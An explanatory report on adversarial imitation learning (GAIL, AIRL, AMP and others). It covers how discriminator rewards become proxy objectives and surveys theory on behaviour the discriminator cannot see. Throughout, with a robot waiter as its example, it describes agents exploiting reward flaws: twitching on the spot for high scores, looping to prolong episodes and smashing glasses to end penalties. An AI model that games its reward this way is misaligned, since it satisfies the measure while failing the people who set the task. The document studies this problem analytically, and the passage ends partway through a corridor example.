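# Discriminator rewards in imitation learning and the neglect of unmeasured behaviour

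## Imitation, rewards and what a discriminator can see

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a second program, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's recorded behaviour from the learner's. The more expert-like the discriminator rates the learner's behaviour, the more reward the learner gets. The discriminator works only from the inputs its designer supplies, and those inputs seldom cover everything the designer cares about. The learner may therefore match the expert in whatever affects the reward and neglect the rest.

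### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, such as the program that controls a robot or a video game character. At each moment the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and responds with an *action*. For a robot, the state might list the angle and speed of every joint, and the action might be a set of torques for the motors. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In current work the policy is usually a neural network and often gives a probability for each possible action instead of one fixed choice.

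After each action the agent also receives a *reward*, a single number. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the sum of these numbers. Later rewards normally count for less in the sum. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives an example in which each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Everything the designer wants has to reach the policy through this sum, so if two ways of behaving earn the same total, the method favours neither.

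Writing a good reward by hand is hard. Someone who wants a robot to walk like a person can reward speed and penalise falls, and may well get a robot that moves fast and stays upright but lurches grotesquely. This difficulty is the usual reason for turning to imitation. People often know how to demonstrate a task without knowing how to program it, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. The designer therefore collects *demonstrations*, which are recordings of expert behaviour, and the agent learns from them.

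The expert may be a person who steers the robot with a joystick or wears a motion-capture suit. It may also be a hand-written controller, or a policy from an earlier round of training. Some recordings include the expert's actions, and others contain only the states the expert passed through. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word "demonstrations" for recordings with actions and call the others "observations". This report uses "demonstrations" for both.

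### From copying to classifying

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* does this by training the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, as one would train any other predictor. It can work even with a small network. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Its network, which had a single hidden layer of five units, turned small camera images into steering commands, and the vehicle drove itself across North America.

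Small mistakes compound in cloning. A slightly inaccurate policy takes the agent into a state slightly outside the recordings, where its next action is worse and takes it further away. The recordings hold few examples of recovery, because a good expert rarely needs to recover. One remedy is to have the expert label the states the learner strays into, but then the expert has to be available throughout training.

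*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available, then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as one between how an expert acts and why. A recovered reward can carry over to conditions the expert never faced, where a copied action might be useless. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation, however, because they run a full round of reinforcement learning each time they revise their estimate of the reward.

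In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants the actions should have to learn a reward function first. Their method, GAIL, is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. GAIL replaces the image generator with a policy. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training loop. The agent runs its current policy and stores the experience, the discriminator trains on that experience and the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then updates the policy using a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

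Santana illustrates one round with invented scores. The discriminator gives the expert's trajectory 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. A policy update raises the learner's score to 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour and lowers that behaviour's score to 0.5, so the learner must improve again. This score is usually written D, with high values for expert-like behaviour. (Ho and Ermon labelled the classes the other way round, so in their formulas a high D marks the learner.) Ideally, the loop ends when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert. A discriminator that keeps learning in this way is *co-trained*, whereas a *frozen* one is trained beforehand and stays fixed while the agent learns.

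Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, in which a humanoid body has to run without falling, behaviour cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning did better on a reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also used a lot of simulated experience, about as much as it had taken to train the experts from a reward.

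These results are limited evidence about neglect. Ho and Ermon trained the experts on a known cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and scored the imitators on that same function. They gave the discriminator the whole state and the action, and did not test what happens to behaviour when information about it is withheld. Two older methods in the same comparison are slightly more relevant because they build their rewards from a fixed list of features. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both did worse than a policy that picks its actions at random. That is suggestive, but the simple form of those rewards may be as much to blame as any missing feature.

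According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), the rewards that GAIL learns may not correspond to any true reward. They can still be used to match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. A high score from the discriminator therefore means that the behaviour resembles the recordings in whatever the discriminator receives as input, but not necessarily that the agent did the job well. The *discriminator reward* is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for an objective that nobody could measure in full.

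### A robot waiter

A hypothetical two-legged restaurant robot carries a tray in one hand. Its builders record experienced waiters carrying full trays from the kitchen to the tables, and they train a discriminator on the recordings. The discriminator receives the angles and speeds of the hips, knees, ankles and trunk, but no information about the glasses on the tray. The robot's whole reward comes from this discriminator, so the robot is rewarded for walking like a waiter.

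*AMP* (2021) uses a similar arrangement. A discriminator learns from a library of motion clips and provides a "style" reward for simulated characters, which have separate tasks to carry out in that style. This is attractive because nobody has to define good movement or choose which clip the character should follow at each moment.

The function that turns the full state into the discriminator's inputs is the *feature map*. A discriminator "sees" something only in the sense that the feature map includes it. Every designer has to choose a feature map, and leaving things out is often the right choice. Osa and colleagues list "What should we imitate?" among the basic questions of the field, because recordings contain redundant information and movements that the learner ought not to copy. For example, a robot learning to serve tables has nothing to learn from a waiter scratching his ear.

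The glasses are a different case, because the builders do care about them. An aspect of behaviour is a *measured dimension* if it affects the reward, and an *unmeasured dimension* if it matters to the designer but does not affect the reward. The robot's gait is measured and its spilling is unmeasured. Even if a camera over the dining room filmed every spill, spilling would remain unmeasured unless the camera's output affected the reward. The ear-scratching is neither, since nobody cares about it.

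What happens to the drinks? Several quite different things could, and people who argue about "neglect" often have different ones in mind.

Suppose the builders first train the robot with behaviour cloning, so that it carries the tray level, and then switch to the discriminator reward. The same network controls the legs and the arm, so each update that improves the stride also changes the arm's movement slightly, and nothing in the reward corrects the change. After thousands of updates, the robot walks well but holds the tray at fifteen degrees, and the glasses slide off. This is *drift*, in which an unmeasured dimension changes because nothing in the reward holds it in place. Drift has no preferred direction, so the same process might have levelled a tray that started out crooked.

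Now give the robot a rigid wrist. Early in training it creeps along with a stiff trunk, which keeps the drinks still and looks nothing like the recordings. The discriminator scores this low. Training raises the score by giving the robot the waiters' brisk stride, and with no flexible wrist to absorb the jolts, every step slops wine over the rims. The spilling has got worse *because* the walking got better. This is *displacement*, in which improvement on a measured dimension uses up something that an unmeasured one needs, here the slow and steady pace. (Economists have models of the same effect in employees whose pay depends on only part of their work.)

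To tell drift from displacement, we can ask how much reward the robot would lose if an engineer corrected the unmeasured dimension by hand. Levelling the drifted tray would lose no reward, because the robot could go on walking exactly as before. Slowing the rigid-wristed robot down would reduce its walking reward at every step, and further training would soon speed it up again. Drift may therefore need only a minor correction, such as a small extra penalty for tilt. With displacement, the designer must decide how much waiter-like walking to give up to save a given amount of wine. *Neglect* covers both cases whenever the unmeasured dimension ends up worse.

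*Exploitation* is a different problem, in which the agent earns high reward without behaving like the expert even on the dimension that the reward is supposed to measure. For example, the robot might happen to find that twitching its hips rapidly on the spot beside the kitchen door earns 0.95 from the discriminator. The drinks are fine, but they stay in the kitchen. No waiter ever moved like that, and the discriminator's score is an error that arises because the twitch never appeared in its training data.

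Exploitation and neglect can occur together, but they need different fixes. Adding a spill sensor to the discriminator's inputs addresses the neglect, but the twitch may still earn just as much reward. Training the discriminator on examples of the twitch removes that exploit but still leaves it unable to detect spilled wine. A co-trained discriminator gets such examples automatically, because the agent's own behaviour makes up half of its training data, but a frozen one never gets them.

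The remaining possibility is that nothing goes wrong. The waiters were carrying full trays when the builders recorded them, so the recorded gait keeps a tray steady, at least on a body like a waiter's. If the robot has human proportions and a flexible wrist, matching that gait may also keep its tray steady, even though the reward doesn't measure spilling. This is *coupling*, a physical or statistical link by which matching the measured dimensions also fixes an unmeasured one. Coupling depends on conditions that the reward does not measure. Taller glasses, for example, might break it without lowering the walking score.

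### The question and the evidence

An agent that learns from a partly measured reward may or may not neglect the unmeasured behaviour. The rigid- and flexible-wristed robots above learn from the same recordings and the same discriminator inputs, but only one of them spills the drinks. Even if spilling has no direct effect on the reward, training can reduce it when avoiding spills is coupled to the measured gait. Such coupling may be common, since demonstrations come from experts who were doing the whole job, but imitating a competent expert does not guarantee it. Predicting neglect therefore requires knowing which features of the body, the task and the training determine whether the coupling exists.

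A proof can establish what a perfect match on the discriminator's inputs implies about everything outside them, and a model of incentives can show when effort on one dimension comes at the expense of another. These results hold whenever their assumptions do, but they don't show how often real training meets those assumptions, and real training rarely reaches a perfect match.

Controlled experiments can test whether a discriminator's inputs cause an agent to neglect some behaviour. In the restaurant example, experimenters would train the same robot twice, once with the glasses among the discriminator's inputs and once without, and count the spills each time. If everything else stays equal, the difference in spills is due to the inputs. Experimenters can also deliberately mislead a discriminator and check whether the agent exploits its errors. Most such experiments are small in scale, with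 simulated bodies and short tasks. The experimenter also usually picks the unmeasured dimension in advance, and one picked to make a point may be unusually easy for the agent to neglect.

Reports from people who build working robots and simulations have the opposite strengths. Builders encounter unmeasured dimensions that nobody thought of, and when they add a penalty for jerky motion or excessive torque to the discriminator reward, it suggests they did not trust the discriminator to prevent these problems. But builders also add terms out of habit, and few train a second robot without the extra term to check whether it was needed. Teams also have much more reason to report a problem they fixed than unmeasured behaviour that turned out fine without intervention.

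## How a discriminator's output becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, so a formula has to convert the discriminator's rating of behaviour into one. Researchers use several formulas, which mostly rank behaviour the same way by how expert-like it is. But some also reward an agent for taking longer than necessary, and others for ending the episode early, whatever the demonstrations contain.

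### One round of training

GAIL's training loop computes each step's reward after the discriminator has trained on the new experience and before reinforcement learning updates the policy. AMP instead computes rewards before the discriminator trains, so they come from the previous round's discriminator. Motion-capture clips don't record the actor's muscle forces, so AMP's discriminator receives two successive states instead of a state and an action. AMP also stores the character's past trajectories and draws the discriminator's training batches from them, which keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the latest batch.

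*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) trains both the policy and the discriminator on old experience. Each time it draws an old step from storage, it recomputes the reward, because a stored reward would come from an outdated discriminator. Because of this reuse, the discriminator compares the expert with a mix of all the agent's past policies, not with the current policy alone. Reweighting the old data could correct for this, but DAC worked well without it.

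### What an ideal discriminator computes

Take a single state-action pair. Let p_expert be the share of the expert's steps that consist of this pair, and p_agent the share of the agent's steps. (These shares are the two occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1.) The discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and agent examples. Its training objective adds log D whenever the pair comes from the expert and log(1 − D) whenever it comes from the agent, where log is the natural logarithm. The pair therefore contributes, on average,

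p_expert × log D + p_agent × log(1 − D).

An ideal discriminator can choose D separately for every pair, so it can maximise this expression on its own. The slope with respect to D is p_expert/D − p_agent/(1 − D). Setting the slope to zero gives

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

D is 0.5 if the agent visits the pair as often as the expert does, and 1 if only the expert visits it. Rearranging gives D/(1 − D) = p_expert/p_agent. This is the *density ratio*, or how many times as often the expert visits the pair as the agent does. Most discriminators compute an unbounded number, the *logit*, and then squash it into the range from 0 to 1. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) show in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the ideal logit is the logarithm of the density ratio.

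Even an ideal discriminator measures only relative frequency, and when it receives only some features of the state, that measurement reflects only those features.

Putting the ideal D back into the training objective gives, up to a constant, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two sets of behaviour. This measures how far apart they are, from 0 when the two distributions are identical to log 2 when they do not overlap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes GAIL's objective in this form, with the policy minimising the divergence and receiving a bonus for keeping its actions varied. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that the equivalence holds for a discriminator of unlimited capacity. A real network trained on a few thousand steps only approximates it.

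Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels from this report, which is easy to overlook. Their D is 1 − D in this report's notation, so their agent's reward of −log D becomes −log(1 − D). If someone copies −log D into a program whose discriminator gives high values to the expert, the agent will get the most reward for the least expert-like behaviour.

### Three formulas compared

Suppose one pair makes up 0.6 of the expert's steps and 0.2 of the agent's. The ideal D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The table gives the reward from each common formula in this case, when the two frequencies are equal, and when they are swapped.

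| Reward | Possible values | D = 0.75 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), "positive" | 0 and above | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| log D, "negative" | 0 and below | −0.288 | −0.693 | −1.386 |
| log D − log(1 − D), "log-ratio" | any number | 1.099 | 0 | −1.099 |

The log-ratio reward is the sum of the other two, so *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls it the combination reward. In this example it equals log 3, because the expert visits the pair three times as often as the agent.

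All three rewards rise with D, so they rank steps in the same order, but they rise at different rates. A small increase in the log of the density ratio raises the positive reward in proportion to D, the negative reward in proportion to 1 − D, and the log-ratio reward by the same amount everywhere. The positive reward is therefore steepest where the agent does too little of what the expert does, and nearly flat where the agent does something far more often than the expert. The reverse is true of the negative reward.

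Not every published formula rises with D. FAIRL, a variant that Chirra and colleagues include in their comparison, multiplies the log of the density ratio by the ratio and reverses the sign. In the worked case that comes to −3.30, a heavy penalty for a pair that the agent visits too *rarely*. The formula is meant to make the agent spread out beyond the expert's behaviour and then close in on it. FAIRL did poorly on both benchmark suites that Chirra and colleagues tried.

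### AIRL and its shaping term

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the log-ratio reward with a specially built discriminator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still be useful after training, even if the agent's body or surroundings had changed. In AIRL a network produces a number f for each step, and the discriminator's output is

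D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The program can look this probability up, so the network has to learn only f. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(f)/π(a|s), and the log-ratio reward becomes f − log π(a|s). The subtracted term is a bonus for improbable actions, which keeps the policy from settling too early.

Fu and colleagues then split f into two parts:

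f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, such as 0.99. The function g is meant to represent the reward itself, and the terms with h together form the *shaping term*. When the shaping terms are discounted and summed along a trajectory, the h values of intermediate states cancel. This leaves γ^T h(s_T) − h(s_0), which depends only on the trajectory's first and last states and its length T. A robot waiter might get shaping reward for approaching a table, but it would lose that reward if it retreated. Shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

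Many different shaped rewards therefore explain the same demonstrations equally well, and some of them stop working when the environment changes. Giving h its own network lets it learn the shaping separately from g. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if g receives only the state, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic. In their experiments, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same between training and testing, and better when it changed a lot.

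Rewards that are equal up to a constant can favour different behaviour. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which behaviour is best if all episodes last equally long. But if the agent can end an episode early, the added constant gives it an incentive to keep going.

### Scores without probabilities

AMP's discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. It trains by least squares, aiming at +1 for motion clips and −1 for the character's own movements. The usual squashing function flattens out near 0 and 1, so a confident discriminator gives the policy very little to learn from, and the least-squares score avoids this. The reward is

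max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²].

A score of 1 earns the full reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 or less earns nothing. Scores above 1 also reduce the reward, so the agent gains nothing by exceeding the clips' target score of 1. By the same derivation as before, the ideal score is (p_expert − p_agent)/(p_expert + p_agent). In the worked case, this score is 0.5 and the reward is 0.9375. At a perfect match, the score is 0 and the reward is 0.75.

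Recent humanoid systems still use this formula. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies a scaled version of it to a short sequence of states and adds a task reward. But *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses −log(1 − D) in its version of AMP, so the name AMP doesn't identify the reward formula.

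The *Wasserstein* form uses a discriminator, often called a critic, that scores state-action pairs instead of classifying them. Training pushes the expert's average score as far above the agent's as possible. The critic could widen this gap just by scaling up its scores, so the method requires it to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output can change by no more than the distance its input moves. The largest gap possible under this rule is the Wasserstein distance. According to *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), a GAIL variant called InfoGAIL uses this distance in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the agent can take the critic's score as its reward.

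The Wasserstein distance has an advantage over the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the agent's behaviour never overlaps with the expert's. Suppose the expert always walks at exactly 1 metre per second. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 whether the agent always walks at 0.2 or always at 0.9, because neither speed matches the expert's. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.8 to 0.1. However, it depends on the units of the inputs, so switching from metres to centimetres makes a speed difference count a hundred times as much relative to the other inputs. The critic's zero point is also arbitrary. Adding 5 to all its outputs doesn't change the gap between its average outputs for the expert and the agent, but it raises the agent's reward by 5 at every step.

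### Survival bias and termination bias

Suppose a discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and so provides no information. The positive reward is still 0.693 per step. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that loops forever collects 0.693/0.01, or about 69.3, while an agent that finishes its task in ten steps collects about 6.6. Under the negative reward, the totals are −69.3 and −6.6, so the agent does best by ending the episode as quickly as possible. The log-ratio reward gives both agents 0.

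*Survival bias* is the incentive to prolong an episode, and *termination bias* is the incentive to end it. Both arise because most programs give the agent no reward after an episode ends, which treats the end as worth exactly 0. Ho and Ermon's theory assumes that every trajectory goes on forever, so all policies have the same total weight of steps and a constant reward favours none of them. When episodes can end, a constant reward can favour some policies over others.

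A good discriminator doesn't remove survival bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example with three states: start, middle and goal. The expert goes straight through them in that order. A dawdling agent steps back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The step from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so its ideal D is 0.5 (ignoring the discount in the frequencies). The step from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so with the positive reward, stepping back earns exactly 0. The direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. Although the discriminator identifies the wrong step perfectly, the detour earns more because the agent collects the reward for the step from start to middle twice.

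*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) proves a similar result for an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent can follow the expert until just before the last step and then alternate between non-expert and expert actions forever. This gives a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618, and practitioners normally set it close to 1. If each non-expert action instead receives a penalty equal to the reward for an expert action, neither looping nor quitting early beats finishing. Jena and colleagues therefore call the log-ratio reward "neutral".

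The formulas were tested in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In DistShift, stepping into lava also ends the episode. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
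|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Constant −0.693 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| DAC | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The positive reward clearly failed, with episodes running to the time limit in every environment. The log-ratio reward's advantage over log D is much less certain. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so in the environments with wrong endings the gap is between two and seven episodes out of sixty.

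An agent given a constant penalty of 0.693 per step, with no demonstrations and no learning by the discriminator, solved Empty every time and DistShift about two times in three. Constant rewards also help in tasks where survival is good. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose, an agent trained with an untrained discriminator whose output was fixed at 0.5 reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than behaviour cloning. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, conclude that a constant reward can outperform a learned one whose bias doesn't suit the task. A good score therefore isn't evidence that the agent learned anything from the discriminator unless someone has also tried a constant reward.

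These incentives can affect behaviour about which the discriminator receives no information. For example, the restaurant robot's builders might end the episode whenever a glass falls. Under the positive reward, the robot would then lose all future reward when a glass fell, so it would learn to hold its tray level even though the discriminator receives only leg and trunk movements. Under the negative reward, it would learn to throw the drinks on the floor as it leaves the kitchen, because a falling glass would end the penalties. Ending the episode makes breakage a measured dimension in both cases, but with opposite signs. AMP uses a benign version of this: its reward is never negative, and on most tasks the episode ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground, so a character that falls loses all its later reward.

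One way to reduce the bias is to make every episode the same length, as Chirra and colleagues did for their simulated robots. DAC instead adds an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends, and the discriminator learns a reward for being there. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach or push blocks quickly. Given 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely with the ordinary positive reward, while DAC learned fast. But DAC marks every ending with the same flag, so its discriminator can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one by the final state. Jena and colleagues blame this for DAC's score of 26% in GoToDoor, about what an agent would get by opening a door at random.

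The log-ratio reward isn't reliably neutral either. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so D is low and nearly every reward is negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this caused AIRL's poor results on a set of small arcade games. Arulkumaran and Lillrank, who gave GAIL the log-ratio reward, got an average score of 13 on Hopper, compared with about 1,006 for behaviour cloning. Termination bias would produce a score like that, but they didn't try the other formulas, so they can't show that it was the cause.

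### Why the reward keeps moving

The formula for the ideal D includes the agent's behaviour, so the reward for a given step changes whenever the agent changes. If the agent takes up an expert habit, p_agent rises, D falls, and the reward for that habit falls too. This is deliberate, because it stops the agent from repeating a single expert-like behaviour. It also means that reinforcement learning has to optimise a reward that keeps changing as the agent learns.

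When the agent matches the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 for every step that either takes, and each formula gives a constant reward: 0.693, −0.693, 0, or 0.75 in AMP. The reward then no longer distinguishes one step from another. Fu and colleagues point out that this makes GAIL's final discriminator unsuitable as a reward for anything else. AIRL avoids the problem because f can still vary when its D is 0.5 everywhere. At that point f equals log π(a|s), the log of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

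D is just as uninformative when the discriminator perfectly separates the agent's movements from the recordings, because every step the agent takes then scores close to 0. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested how easily this happens in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*. They used AMP with a probability-based discriminator to train a simulated humanoid to walk, and froze the policy at various points. They then retrained the discriminator to tell the frozen policy's movements from the recordings. It reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, even against a policy that had trained on 5 million samples, and its output for the agent's movements fell towards zero.

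In another experiment, Diwan and colleagues paused the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and continued training the discriminator. The policy's rewards varied widely even though the policy no longer changed, and their range differed greatly between the three stopping points. The variation was smaller for policies that had trained longer. Diwan and colleagues' explanation is that the discriminator trains only on the expert's behaviour and the agent's, so its output for any other behaviour is arbitrary, and a policy update can easily lead the agent to behave in ways the discriminator hasn't trained on. This happens less often as the agent gets closer to the expert.

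The experiment shows that the reward can fluctuate widely without any change in behaviour, but it may overstate the problem in ordinary training, where the policy also changes and the discriminator gets only a limited number of updates each round. AMP also includes a *gradient penalty*, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing sharply around the recorded movements, and its developers found this crucial for stable training. Despite the instability, AMP had a lower average pose error than Diwan and colleagues' own method on four of the six motions they compared. Their method learns its rewards from the demonstrations beforehand and keeps them fixed. Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods do so well, and suggest that the constantly changing input may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

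On walking, their method and AMP both had an average pose error of 0.51 metres. But the pelvis of AMP's character moved with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 736 m/s³, compared with 361 for their method and 130 in the recordings. A discriminator that receives two successive states gets velocities and can infer an acceleration, but it needs at least three states to work out jerk. AMP's character may have been jerky because nothing in the reward measured jerk. The unstable reward or the simulated contact between the feet and the floor could also be responsible, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

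### A search for better formulas

The standard formulas come from mathematical measures of the distance between distributions, and nobody chose those measures for how well agents learn from them. Chirra and colleagues searched for a formula on that basis instead. They started from four known formulas and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones, written as short programs. For each candidate they trained an agent to play a simplified Space Invaders, then measured the Wasserstein distance between its play and the expert's. The best candidates became the parents of the next generation. The search covered 200 formulas in three hours, and the winner was

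0.5 × sigmoid(x) × [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the discriminator's logit and sigmoid is the usual squashing function, so that sigmoid(x) is D.

This reward lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.675 in the worked case and 0.25 at a perfect match. At x = −2, where the agent visits a pair about seven times as often as the expert does, it is 0.002, while the ordinary positive reward is 0.127. Chirra and colleagues found that near-random behaviour tends to fall near x = −2. They think the new formula works because its reward is almost zero there but still steep enough to guide an agent that is doing moderately well. Two simpler S-shaped curves with the same range, which fall off less sharply, did worse.

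On Space Invaders, the new formula brought the agent's play 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's reward did and raised its score by 12.5%. It also beat all the standard formulas on two other arcade games. On the simulated robots, its average was higher than theirs, but AIRL's median was slightly better. The advantage depended on how the discriminator was trained. Across five regularisation settings, including no regularisation, the new formula did best in three and GAIL's in two.

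The formula doesn't correspond to any standard distance between distributions, so it has no guarantee that the agent will converge on the expert's behaviour. It is also never negative, which favours longer episodes. At a perfect match, with a discount of 0.99, the total discounted reward is 25 for looping forever and about 2.4 for finishing in ten steps. The search could hardly have penalised this preference, since staying alive is good play in Space Invaders. The robot tests used episodes of fixed length, and none of the games rewards a quick finish, so the formula has not been tested on a task like Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, where the positive reward failed almost every time.

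## Theory: what matching guarantees about features the discriminator cannot see

Two states that give the discriminator the same inputs receive the same reward, even if the designer would rate them very differently. Theoretical results can bound the resulting harm and identify the conditions under which there is none.

### Same features, same reward

Write z for the quantities that the feature map passes to the discriminator and u for the rest of the state. In the restaurant, z is the robot's gait and u is the condition of its tray. Every formula in the previous section turns D(z) into a reward, and u doesn't appear in it. If the robot walks identically with a level tray and with a tray tilted at fifteen degrees, it earns the same reward at every step. (AIRL is a partial exception. Its bonus for improbable actions depends on the policy's action probabilities, which can vary with u. But that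 bonus favours variety, not level trays.)

The formula for the ideal D still holds, with p_expert(z) and p_agent(z) each summing the probabilities of all states that share the same z. Suppose the robot matches the waiters' gait perfectly. Then D is 0.5 at every step and the reward is constant, even if the robot spills every drink. A discriminator that also received the tray's tilt could distinguish this robot from the waiters at every step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would then be log 2, its maximum, but on gait alone it is 0.

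A standard identity gives the amount of mismatch that can stay hidden. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_agent/p_expert) over the agent's steps and is zero only if the two distributions agree:

mismatch in z and u together = mismatch in z + average mismatch in u given z.

Training on the discriminator reward reduces the first term on the right, but the reward does not measure the second. If the waiters hold the tray level in 90% of steps and the robot does so in 50%, regardless of gait, the second term is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It can stay at that value while the first term falls to zero.

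Training may still affect the unseen features u indirectly, because reinforcement learning also counts later rewards. Spilled wine makes the floor slippery, and a robot that slips loses walking reward. Two states with the same z earn the same immediate reward but can differ in total reward, and training will favour the one that leads to better walking.

Matching gives a strong guarantee for measured behaviour. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, show that if the divergence between agent and expert is at most ε, the agent's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). For behaviour cloning, the worst case grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and its square is 10,000. Their proof assumes that the discriminator receives the whole state and the action, but the same reasoning covers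 any objective that depends only on z. An objective that includes the tray needs a different kind of bound.

### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) assume that the true reward of a state is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists everything that matters and the weight vector w has length 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may delete some features or combine several into one.

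Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature under policy π, so that the policy's true total reward is w·μ(π). If the learner matches the expert perfectly on what it receives, then Aμ is the same for both. The difference between their feature totals then lies in the *kernel* of A, which is the set of changes that A turns into zero. The *teaching risk* is the most true reward that a kernel change of length 1 can carry:

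ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1.

The teaching risk ρ is 0 if no invisible change affects the true reward, and 1 if no visible change does. When A only deletes features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the deleted features' squared weights. Suppose the restaurant's owner gives walking well a weight of 0.8 and keeping the glasses upright a weight of 0.6. A learner that receives only the walking feature has a teaching risk of 0.6.

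Theorem 1 of the paper covers imperfect matches too. If the mismatch in what the learner receives is below ε, the gap in true reward between expert and learner is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρ × diam.

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any change perpendicular to its kernel, and diam is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Better imitation shrinks the first term but does not affect the second.

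If each of the owner's two features is scored from 0 to 1 at every step, with a discount of 0.99, each total can reach 100. A perfect waiter earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 140. A robot that matches the gait but spills everything earns 80, a loss of 60. The theorem's bound on the loss is higher, at 0.6 × 141, or about 85, because diam also counts policies that walk badly.

The bound also does not account for coupling. Teaching risk depends on the owner's weights and on A, but not on the robot's body, so it is 0.6 for both the rigid and the flexible wrist, even though with the flexible wrist there may be no policy that matches the gait and still spills the drinks.

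Haug and colleagues found the bound overly conservative in their tests, which used a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features and a random A for each learner. Performance varied less as teaching risk fell, so a low risk is reassuring. But a high risk predicts little about performance, because many learners with a fairly high risk also did well. Doing well despite a high risk was easier when later rewards kept most of their value, since a learner could then succeed by eventually finding any rewarding place.

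### The five-cell corridor

The worst case can still happen. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must step left or right every turn. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell.

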